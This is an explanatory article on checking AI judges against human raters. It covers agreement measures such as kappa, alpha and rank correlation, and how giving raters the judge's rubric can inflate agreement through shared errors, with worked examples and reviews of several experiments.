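# Does giving human raters the model's instructions make them grade like the model?

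## How people's grades are used to check an AI judge

An AI judge, also called an "autorater" or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other AI systems. It reads a question and an answer and returns a score or a pass or fail, or it reads two answers and chooses between them. Developers turned to AI judges because chatbots write free-form text that no simple program can mark against an answer key, and because human graders are slow and cost money. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found an AI judge in under 1% of those from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers.

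The usual way to check whether an AI judge grades well is to have people (raters) grade a sample of the same outputs and count how often their grades match the judge's. This rate is called human–AI agreement.

Human raters need instructions, which here means everything a grader reads before grading, including the purpose of the task, the possible grades and what earns each one. Researchers often give them the same instructions as the AI judge. This seems reasonable, since two graders who answer different questions will disagree just because the questions differ. But if the judge's instructions pull people's grades toward the judge's, part of the agreement comes from the instructions, and high agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

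### How agreement became the test

The practice took its present form in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight raters, most of them graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first part of the questions, leaving ties out, GPT-4 and a rater chose the same answer 85% of the time, while two raters did so 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong AI judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, and is therefore a cheap substitute for human raters.

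The comparison slightly favors the judge, according to the paper's appendix. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, so human–human agreement on that item is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three raters and scores 2/3. A judge can therefore beat the human–human figure just by voting with the majority. The majority vote itself matched individual raters 90% of the time, which is the highest score a judge could get, so GPT-4's 85% was high but not superhuman.

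Raters in that study saw on-screen instructions close to GPT-4's prompt. The instructions asked them to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to let the length of an answer influence them. In Chatbot Arena, the other half of the study, members of the public put their own questions to two chatbots and voted by personal preference. GPT-4 agreed with 87% of those votes, again excluding ties. The two halves used different questions and chatbots, so comparing their figures cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, but the comparison does not suggest a large effect.

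Agreement with people is still the standard test of an AI judge. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) describe agreement with the intended grading policy as a central quality criterion for a judge, and say researchers commonly measure it against human grades. They add that this agreement can decline after deployment as the cases change. However, of the 679 papers with an AI judge that Yang and colleagues counted, only 254 compared the judge with human grades.

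### A typical validation

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 2,225 data-analysis requests, for a total of about 11,000 answers. An AI judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, itself one of the five) compared each answer with a stored correct one and scored it 1 or 0. To check the judge, the researchers had people grade 450 of these answers, 75 from each of six subject areas and 90 from each model; only the judge graded the rest. The judge had passed about half of the 450. Three raters graded 150 each. They saw the question, the stored answer, the model's answer and the judge's instructions, but not the judge's score or its reasons. Their grades matched the judge's on 419 of the 450 answers, or 93%.

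People check only a sample of the AI judge's labels because labelling every response by hand would take too much work. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) states that "manual annotation at this scale is not feasible," so it used a judge to label every response and had an expert check 320 of them using the same codebook.

Two details of the LongDS-Bench check limit what its 93% figure can show. Each answer had only one rater, so the check doesn't show how often two people would have agreed. The task is also close to clerical, because the instructions require numbers to match exactly, without rounding, and graders find it much harder to agree on something like whether an essay is engaging.

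### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to read, but two graders who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The counts from Xu and colleagues make a convenient example:

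| | Rater: wrong | Rater: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: wrong** | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| **Judge: correct** | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| **Total** | 234 | 216 | 450 |

Observed agreement is (212 + 207) / 450 = 0.931. The judge marked 49.1% of the answers wrong and the raters 52.0%, so by chance both would mark 0.491 × 0.520 = 25.5% of answers wrong. The same calculation for "correct" gives 0.509 × 0.480 = 24.4%. Chance agreement is the total of the two, 0.500, and kappa is (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.86.

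The correction matters most when one grade is rare. Suppose the rater and the judge each fail five of 100 answers, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is slightly below zero because they agree on none of the failures. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than the raters. In the table above, the judge was more lenient: it passed 22 answers that raters failed and failed only nine that raters passed.

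For scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a grade that is one step off less than a grade that is four steps off. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but there is no set threshold for how much agreement is enough. Many researchers instead check whether the judge agrees with a person about as well as a second person does. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts graded the same items. On one of three scores, their kappas with each other ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, and the judge's 0.77 fell inside that range. Results on the other two scores were similar, and on that basis the judge was used to score everything. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian entrance exams, accepted a judge that agreed with its two reviewers less than they agreed with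 each other. The reviewers reached 0.82 with each other and only 0.69 and 0.64 with the judge. The paper described this as comparable to MT-Bench, although the MT-Bench figures are percentages, not kappas.

Cohen's kappa needs two graders who have both graded every item. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of graders and allows for missing grades. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between grades of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement between grades drawn at random from the whole pool. For pass-or-fail grades, disagreement is the share of pairs that differ. In the table above, Dₒ is 31/450 = 0.069 and Dₑ is 0.500, so alpha is 0.86, the same as kappa. Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) chose alpha in *Tiny Moves* because they wanted one figure for two raters and the judge together, and alpha extends to more than two graders.

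Rank correlation compares only the order in which a rater and the judge rank the items, not the grades themselves. Suppose a rater gives three essays a 1, a 2 and a 4, and the judge gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. Percent agreement is zero, but both order every pair of essays the same way, so Kendall's tau is 1. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (versions that allow for ties adjust this formula). Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, use tau because AI judges often compress or shift the scale compared with people. However, tau cannot detect when a judge grades every item two points too high.

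*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used Spearman's rho, another rank correlation, to compare the judge's grades with the average of three raters' grades. The correlation was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Both values were higher than the raters' agreement with one another, probably because averaging smooths out each person's noise, according to the paper. It is easier for a judge to agree with an average than for one rater to agree with another, and GPT-4 had a similar advantage when it was compared with the majority vote.

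### What raters can see of the judge

Giving raters "the same instructions" can mean several things. For example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and a chatbot answers, "Rinse it in cold water, then soak it in bleach." An AI judge has graded this answer, and a human rater is about to grade it too. The rater might see any of the following, usually along with the items listed above it.

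| What the rater sees | For the wine-stain answer |
|---|---|
| Task framing: what the task is for and what role to play | "You are a careful editor choosing answers for a household-advice site." |
| Answer options and scale | "Give a whole number from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent)." |
| Rubric: written criteria, often with a description of each score | "5: works, with every warning a reader needs. 3: works, but lacks a warning. 1: does not work." |
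| Scored example: another answer with the grade it should get | "How do I clean an oven? 'Spray on oven cleaner and wipe.' Score: 3." |
| The judge's prompt, word for word | All of the above in the judge's wording, plus lines meant for a machine: "Think step by step. End with 'Score:' and a number." |
| The judge's reasons on this item | "The method works on cotton, but the answer does not warn that bleach ruins silk and wool." |
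| The judge's answer on this item, or suggestion | "Score: 3." |

A rater learns how to grade in general from the first five rows, while the last two also show how the judge assessed the specific answer being graded. Seeing the judge's score in advance can anchor the rater, pulling their own score toward it. The order of the rows is approximate, because the judge's reasons usually reveal its score, and an example that closely resembles the item can reveal more than a vague prompt copied in full.

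Published validations differ in how much of the judge's instructions or output they show raters. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of writing assistants, raters and three AI judges compared finished documents on the same five-point scale. For a separate task, labelling chat messages, two PhD students followed the model's guidelines. Dobrowolska and colleagues gave raters the judge's exact prompt. Zheng and colleagues went further and showed raters GPT-4's judgment whenever their vote differed from it, then asked whether the judgment was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

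In one study, Xu and colleagues had raters check the labels an AI agent had given when sorting models' mistakes into types. For 200 mistakes, raters chose a type without seeing the agent's label and matched it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, they saw the label and its supporting evidence first, and accepted the label 89% of the time. The gap only suggests that seeing the label increased agreement, because the two sets contained different mistakes and the second deliberately included hard borderline cases.

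### More agreement is not more accuracy

New instructions may make raters agree more with each other, agree more with the judge, or grade correctly more often. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and each needs its own measurement. Checking whether raters are right requires a reference standard, a source of correct answers that depends on neither the raters' instructions nor the judge.

Four invented answers are enough to tell them apart. Two raters grade the answers, then grade them again with the line "when in doubt, pass" added to their instructions.

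| Answer | Correct grade | Judge | Rater A, before | Rater B, before | Both raters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The raters agree with each other on two of the four answers before the change and on all four afterwards. Each rater still matches the judge on three answers and is still right on three. The new line gave the raters a rule for the doubtful cases but no knowledge of which answers were good.

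Now suppose the new line had reflected how the judge grades, so that both raters failed answer 2 and passed answer 3. They would agree with each other and with the judge on all four answers but be right on only two. A validation without a reference standard would record this as a perfect result, even though half the grades would be shared errors, which are mistakes that graders make on the same item for the same reason.

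People given an AI judge's exact prompt can still grade more like each other than like the judge, as *Tiny Moves* shows. Its judge had to decide whether 27 steps of known biological processes appeared in texts written by a model. Two expert raters did the same with the judge's prompt, without seeing its grades or each other's. On whether the text named the right starting molecules, the experts' alpha with each other was 0.93, but with the judge it was 0.41 for one expert and 0.49 for the other. When the researchers reviewed the labels with the raters, they found that the experts and the judge had interpreted the same words differently. The judge accepted texts that named only the parts of a molecular complex, which the experts rejected. It also rejected texts that named one member of a protein family in place of the whole family, which the experts accepted. Presumably the experts, both biologists,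 shared conventions that the prompt did not spell out. On a simpler task with 20 items, for which the raters also had the judge's prompt, every alpha was 0.9 or higher. Both samples are small.

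## What agreement proves when both graders follow the same instructions

Counting matches does not distinguish correct grades from shared errors, but researchers often have no other way to check the grades. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that many applications, such as rating the quality of a chatbot's answers, have no ground truth to compare grades against. Researchers therefore treat agreement well above chance as a sign that the grades contain a real signal.

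Agreement between graders is often a sign that they are accurate. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) started from the intuition that classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) are more likely to be correct when they agree. They combined this with logical rules, such as which categories exclude each other, and estimated accuracy on four data sets to within a few percent without using any correct answers. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when graders have a reason to make the same mistakes, and reading the same instructions can give them one.

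### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose grades are pass or fail and every item has a correct grade. The judge is right on a share p of the items and the rater on a share q. If their errors are independent, meaning that knowing where one grader went wrong doesn't help predict where the other did, both are right on pq of the items and both are wrong on (1 − p)(1 − q). Each item has only one possible wrong grade, so the graders also agree when both are wrong, and their total agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

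Errors that coincide more often than this raise agreement further. Let c be the covariance of the two graders' errors, which is the share of items that both get wrong minus (1 − p)(1 − q). Imagine moving one of the judge's errors onto an item that the rater also gets wrong. Neither grader's accuracy changes, but two disagreements disappear: the judge's old error becomes an item on which both are right, and the rater's error becomes one on which both are wrong. Hence the factor of 2:

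agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

If two graders are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If pass and fail are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36.

Now suppose both graders receive the same new instructions. On 90 of 100 items the instructions help: each grader is right 85% of the time, and their errors are still independent. On the other 10 the instructions mislead, and each grader is right only 10% of the time. Agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% on the 90 items and 0.10² + 0.90² = 82% on the 10, or 75.25% overall. Kappa rises to about 0.51, but accuracy falls to 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5%.

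Graders who were right 77.5% of the time and erred independently would agree on only 65.1% of items, less than before the change. The other 10.1 points of agreement come from the covariance term, 2c. The covariance arises because both graders are weak on the same 10 items. Neither has copied the other, and their errors are still independent within each group of items. The share of matching grades that are correct also fell, from 94% before the change to 87% after it.

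The result for agreement hardly depends on how many items the instructions spoil:

| Instructions | Accuracy of each grader | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| New, misleading on 0 of 100 items | 85% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| New, misleading on 5 of 100 | 81.25% | 74.9% | 0.50 |
| New, misleading on 10 of 100 | 77.5% | 75.25% | 0.51 |
| New, misleading on 20 of 100 | 70% | 76% | 0.52 |

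The new instructions improve accuracy only if they mislead graders on fewer than about seven items in 100. They improve agreement in every row, and most in the row where accuracy is lowest.

Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore requires an assumption about c. A researcher might assume that the graders make independent errors, are equally accurate, and do better than guessing. The researcher could then set p² + (1 − p)² equal to the agreement rate and solve for the accuracy p. The 68% agreement before the change gives an accuracy of 80%, which is correct. The 75.25% agreement after the change gives 85.5%, which is eight points too high, so the researcher would report an improvement when accuracy had fallen.

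Unless we assume that graders' errors are independent, there are too many unknowns to work out their error rates from how often they agree. Two graders have two individual error rates and one joint error rate, but the researcher observes only one agreement rate. Adding more graders does not solve this by itself. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) counts 8,191 unknown error rates for 13 classifiers whose errors may depend on one another, and reduces the number to 13 by assuming that the errors are independent.

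Agreement can also equal accuracy by luck. According to *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), one grader's accuracy minus the agreement rate equals the other grader's error rate minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. Agreement therefore equals the first grader's accuracy whenever the first grader shares half of the second's errors. In the worked example, agreement is closer to accuracy after the change (75.25% agreement, 77.5% accuracy) than before it (68% and 80%), although both graders got worse.

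The agreement rate between two graders sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. Whenever they differ on a pass-or-fail item, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus half the disagreement rate. With 75.25% agreement, the limit is 87.6%. The lower limit is of little use because the graders could both be wrong on every item they agreed on, which would make their average accuracy 12.4%. High agreement therefore does not prove that the graders are accurate.

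### Adding more raters

Asking more people looks like a remedy, and Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, supports it. The theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012), argue that independence usually fails even when voters never communicate. In their example, a government asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming and keeps the economists apart. If they all study the same misleading evidence about the health of the banks, most will be wrong together. A theory they all rely on would have the same effect, as would weather that gives them all headaches. Dietrich and Spiekermann call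 such influences common causes. In their revised theorem, voters are independent only when the common causes are held fixed. A larger group is then more certain to be right on "easy" problems, where each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and more certain to be wrong on difficult ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy, with borderline problems counting half.

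A rubric that every rater has read is a common cause of this kind. In the worked example, a majority of five raters would be right on 94% of items under the old instructions, and larger panels would approach 100%. Under the new instructions, five raters reach 88%, and no panel of any size gets past 90%, because the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong on the 10 misleading items. In a later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Instructions can create this tension, since the text that makes raters more accurate on most items also makes their mistakes on the rest correlated.

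Counting each match as independent evidence can make a shared error look more certain. If graders are right 80% of the time and err independently, each one who supports a label multiplies the odds that it is correct by four. Starting from even odds, two graders bring the odds to 16 to 1, and three bring them to 64 to 1. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that updating this way can produce arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label when the graders share a persistent bias. They list common prompts and evaluation criteria among the possible sources of such bias in AI judges. If graders would approve a label equally often whether it was correct or merely favored by the bias, more approvals provide no evidence about which is the case.

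AI judges can share errors even when each one agrees well with human graders. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found that each of its two AI judges matched the human graders with a kappa of about 0.8, close to the agreement between humans. Yet the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so the second judge was a weaker check on the first than its kappa alone would suggest.

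### Shared error in the SILICON framework

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, give a version of the identity for any number of categories. SILICON is their procedure for labeling text with language models in management research. They write R for the rate at which the model matches the human label and T for the rate at which it matches the truth. People err at a rate e, and when they do, they are equally likely to pick any of the wrong categories. With K categories in all:

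R = aT + b + J, where a = 1 − e − e/(K − 1) and b = e/(K − 1)

J is the "co-labeling covariance", the agreement beyond what graders with independent errors would reach. For two categories, a = 1 − 2e, b = e and J = 2c. In the worked example, J rises from 0 to 0.10.

When the human labels stay fixed, so do a and b, and a rise in agreement reflects a real gain in accuracy if it exceeds the rise in J. A researcher can compare two models or two prompts this way. New guidelines are harder to assess because they change the human labels too. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep one set of human labels, made under carefully refined guidelines. They measure how well a model matches those labels when it follows the refined guidelines and when it follows a rough first version. Across six tasks, the refined guidelines raised kappa by 0.1 to 0.5.

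They interpret that gain as a gain in accuracy by assuming that J does not rise. They assume this because clearer guidelines plausibly make the model and the people less likely to both be wrong. If so, the gain in agreement understates the gain in accuracy.

The assumption fails when the refined guidelines are clear but mistaken about some kind of item. In this comparison, the people always follow the refined guidelines, while the model switches from the rough guidelines to the refined ones. With the rough guidelines, the model may label the affected items correctly and disagree with the people. With the refined ones, it makes the same mistake as the people, and J rises. The reason given for the assumption is also too weak, because J measures how far errors coincide beyond chance. Suppose two graders each err independently on 20% of items, then improve until both are wrong on the same 3%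 and right on everything else. They are now both wrong on 3% of items instead of 4%, but J has risen from 0 to about 0.06.

The assumption is much safer if the guidelines define the category, which is how Cheng and colleagues treat them. A label can then be wrong only if the grader misreads the guidelines, and clearer wording should make that less common.

Cheng and colleagues' data contain a hint of shared error. For each task, three research assistants helped develop the guidelines (the "experts"), and three others received only the finished text (the "crowd workers"). When the task was to sort customer-service messages by intent, mean kappa was 0.61 among the experts and 0.23 among the crowd workers, yet most of the models agreed more with the crowd workers. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a positive J. They argue that experts apply unwritten rules, while models and people who have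 only the text make similar mistakes. That is plausible, but it depends on the experts being right. On another task, deciding whether a product description conveys a sense of connectedness, the models agreed more with the experts.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated J directly. They treated the experts' label as the truth on items where all three agreed, and used the model's match rate on those items as T. For the best model on each task, J was between −0.013 and 0.005 on four of the six tasks, and was −0.074 and −0.118 on the other two. These figures are somewhat reassuring about slips by individual experts. They cannot reveal a fault in the guidelines, because if the guidelines led all three experts to make the same mistake, that mistake would count as the truth.

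The estimate of J also tends to be too low. Items on which experts are unanimous are usually easier, so the match rate on them overstates T, and a higher T means less of the agreement is attributed to J. In the task of classifying business proposals, the estimate of −0.013 is based on the assumption that the model is right on 86% of all the proposals, which is its rate on the unanimous ones. If its accuracy on the whole set were 80%, J would be +0.034.

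### The case for sharing

Researchers can still have good reason to give raters the instructions, because raters without them may answer a different question from the judge. Suppose a hospital's rubric defines a complete discharge summary as one that lists the patient's medicines and a follow-up date. A rater who is asked only whether the summary is "complete" might pass a clear, well-written one with no date. The judge fails it, and the validation records a disagreement even though neither grader made a mistake on the question they were answering. A rater who has the rubric and checks for the date is applying the hospital's definition of completeness, not deferring to the judge, so following the rubric doesn't contaminate the rater's grade.

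Huynh and colleagues say people and AI judges should ideally receive equivalent rubrics that measure the same thing. They add that equivalent rubrics need not look identical, since even human experts and non-experts can need different amounts of detail. But identical text can work. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) gave four language models instructions written for human raters, word for word, on two tasks of judging text generated from data. The best models and combinations of models correlated far more strongly with the human evaluations than individual human raters did. This study gave human instructions to models rather than a judge's prompt to people, but the arithmetic is the same because c does not depend on whom the instructions were written for.

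Firestone (2020) makes a related argument from psychology in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishing what a system does in a test (performance) from what it knows (competence). Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which unsupported objects float, so their clumsiness hides what they know. Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to allow for such incidental limits, for example by placing the machine's limits on people. By that reasoning, a model judge with a rubric and a human rater without one are not taking the same test.

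Firestone also warns that identical conditions are sometimes the wrong ones. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rodents and money to adult humans. In one line of research, people's ability to recognize an object in a small patch of a photograph collapsed below a certain patch size, while the performance of image-recognition programs declined gradually. The programs showed the same collapse when other researchers tested them on patches selected by the programs themselves, so the contrast was less fundamental than it had seemed. For grading, this favors giving human raters and model judges the same task, with instructions in the form that suits each.

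### The case against

Firestone wants to find out whether people and machines process things alike, so agreement on a wrong answer is informative for him. In one of his examples, image-recognition programs confidently labeled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the programs' labels picked the program's answer more often than chance. They chose it as the best label available, without thinking the image showed a crossword puzzle. In a validation, this kind of agreement on a wrong answer would inflate the judge's score.

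The objection to sharing a rubric with raters applies when the rubric stands in for something else, usually quality. Someone who writes a rubric for "helpful" answers has to guess which features make an answer helpful, perhaps clear structure and full coverage. The guess will be wrong for some answers, such as those that spread a one-line solution across five headings. Raters who don't follow the rubric will mark such answers down, and their disagreement with the judge will expose the fault, which would stay hidden if they followed the rubric too.

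Omissions from the rubric cause the same problem. Human raters are useful partly because they notice problems the rubric's writer forgot to cover, such as a recipe that serves peanut sauce to a guest with a peanut allergy. A rater who scores only the listed criteria may notice the allergy risk but have nowhere to record it.

### A factual item and a subjective one

A user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and a chatbot answers, "In 1989." The judge fails the answer because its rubric requires the full date, 9 November 1989. A rater without the rubric would probably pass it, and their disagreement would not be evidence of how well the judge grades. This is a strong reason to give raters the rubric. But suppose the rubric misprints the date as 9 October 1989 and the chatbot gives the correct one. The judge and a rater who trusts the rubric will both fail the answer. This shared error is easy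 to find, because anyone can look up the date in an independent source.

Suppose a user asks for a message to a friend whose father has died. One chatbot writes two plain sentences. Another writes three paragraphs that name the loss, describe the stages of grief and offer help with meals. The rubric rewards "acknowledgment, depth and practical support", so the judge and the raters who follow it all choose the longer message. If the developer wants to know whether messages meet the house style set out in the rubric, those grades are correct and the agreement is meaningful. Researchers call guidelines prescriptive if they impose a standard like this, and descriptive if they ask for the rater's own view.

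The same agreement is weak evidence of which message the friend would rather receive. It shows that people and the judge can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rubric describes what comforts a grieving person. The developer can't look that up and would have to learn it from people's own reactions, but these raters have been told what to value. The developer would have to ask other people who haven't seen the rubric, ideally including some who have recently lost a parent.

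## Experiments that change the guidelines or wording people receive

Researchers can test how instructions affect people's grades by giving different instructions to similar groups and comparing the results. In the experiment closest to a direct test of shared instructions, people and five language models received the same ten prompts. People matched a model only about 1% more closely when they had read its prompt than when they had read a different one. But most of those prompts were one sentence long, and other experiments show that detailed guidelines can change people's labels far more than a sentence does.

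### Detailed guidelines and agreement among people

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, proposed the distinction between descriptive guidelines, which are meant to record the range of people's views, and prescriptive guidelines, which are meant to apply a single view consistently. Disagreement between raters can be a finding under descriptive guidelines, but under prescriptive ones, such as a social media company's moderation policy, it means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps. Neither approach is better in general, but they argue that a project should choose one, because otherwise its labels will serve neither purpose.

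They illustrated the difference with an experiment on hate speech. Sixty crowd workers in the UK, assigned at random to three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The experiment deliberately used difficult posts, each of which had split three earlier raters two to one.

| Group | What the raters read | Pairs of raters who agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
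| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for many raters that estimates chance agreement from each label's share of all votes. The correction for chance is large here. The published figures imply that one label made up about four-fifths of the descriptive group's votes, so chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, only slightly below the observed 73.9%.

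The short definition, which described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. The posts that raters disagreed about also did not differ systematically between the control and descriptive groups. Röttger and colleagues concluded that raters with little guidance rely on their own views. The detailed guidelines may not fully explain the prescriptive group's agreement of 0.78, because that group's prompt also asked raters to set aside their personal feelings, which the control group's prompt, as printed in the appendix, did not.

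The experiment measured only how much people agreed with each other, and no model took part. It still matters for validating an AI judge, because a judge can't match more of the individual labels than the majority vote does. The majority vote matched at most about 86% of individual labels in the descriptive group and at least 94% in the prescriptive group. Detailed guidelines therefore raise the highest score a judge could get, even if they don't make people grade more like a particular judge.

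The experiment also can't show whether the prescriptive group was right more often. By majority vote, the earlier raters had labeled exactly half of the posts hateful. The agreement figures imply that the prescriptive group's majority reversed more than a quarter of those verdicts. But the earlier raters used a different and much shorter definition, so neither set of labels is necessarily wrong.

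### Clearer guidelines for people and models together

A more recent experiment changed the guidelines for people and models at the same time. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 political science studies. They labeled 100 texts per study themselves and gave 13 models the same codebook (the guidelines for labeling texts). On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, the three researchers agreed poorly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27).

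They then wrote a clearer codebook for this task, with sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When the same three people relabeled the same texts, their alpha rose to about 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models from 2024, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with the people under the new codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to apply longer, more complex instructions.

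This result may not show that shared guidelines make people and models agree more, because the people who labeled the texts had also written the new codebook and were seeing the texts for the second time. In the first round, they had avoided discussing hard cases because discussion could have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. Writing the new codebook together may have given them such interpretations anyway.

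The other weakness is that people and models switched codebooks together. Agreement between them could have risen because the people's labels became more consistent, because the models followed the new rules, or both. Separating these explanations requires comparing people using the old codebook with models using the new one, and the reverse. Cheng and colleagues made half of this comparison in the SILICON study when they kept the human labels fixed and changed only the model's guidelines. Agreement rose there too, so better guidelines can bring a model closer to fixed human labels.

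Nakamura and colleagues had no correct answers for these texts, and they doubt that every text has one. They warn that forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by coding them all as zero, may raise agreement but reduce validity. The grading instruction "when in doubt, pass" has the same effect.

### The same prompt changes for people and five models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made the crossed comparison. Researchers call a model "brittle" when small changes to its prompt change its answers, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether people are brittle too. They started from a one-sentence prompt that asked for a label and then varied it in two ways:

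- **Neutral changes** were ones they expected to leave people's answers alone, such as typos, capital letters, a synonym for "rate", or the same labels in a different order.
- **Sensitive changes** were ones they expected to affect people, such as new labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score or an explanation, or a plea to be careful.

They tried about 40 versions per task on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two Llama models, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon3-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered every version 100 times per text, with some randomness, so that its answers formed a distribution, as a group of people's answers would.

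People are more expensive than models, so the human study covered only two tasks, rating how offensive a comment is and naming the emotion in a description of an event. For each task, Li and colleagues used ten prompts, the original and nine variants. They chose most of the variants to cover a range of large, medium and small effects on the models. Ten people labeled each text under each prompt. Each person saw only one version of the prompt per task, and it appeared again above every text.

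To compare two sets of answers, the study used Jensen–Shannon divergence. For label distributions P and Q, with M as their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

Each sum runs over the labels. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they share no labels. If ten people split evenly between "slightly offensive" and "moderately offensive" under one prompt, and all ten choose "slightly offensive" under another, the divergence is 0.31.

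The table shows how far each change moved the offensiveness ratings from those under the original prompt. The last column gives the result of a chi-squared test of whether people's answers changed by more than chance would explain.

| Change to the prompt | Five models, lowest to highest | People | Significant change in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
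| Misspelled labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| "Please be careful with your rating" | 0.04–0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| New labels, from "not offensive" to "extreme" | 0.19–0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| A scale from 1 to 7 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Definitions of offensiveness and of each label | 0.16–0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
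| Request for a confidence score | 0.19–0.43 | 0.33 | Yes |

Most of each figure for people is probably noise, which is why these figures look high and nearly constant. Two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even if they read the same prompt. Changing "or" to "and" produced a divergence of 0.31, though it can hardly have altered anyone's opinion of a comment. The significance test is therefore more informative than the size of the divergence. The models' figures are less noisy because they come from 100 answers per text.

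New labels and formats changed how both people and models answered. On the emotion task, replacing the labels with near-synonyms, such as "grief" for "sadness" and "monotony" for "boredom", affected people most, with a divergence of 0.44 compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for the other changes. Some of this effect is unsurprising, since a person who would call a meeting boring might not call it monotonous.

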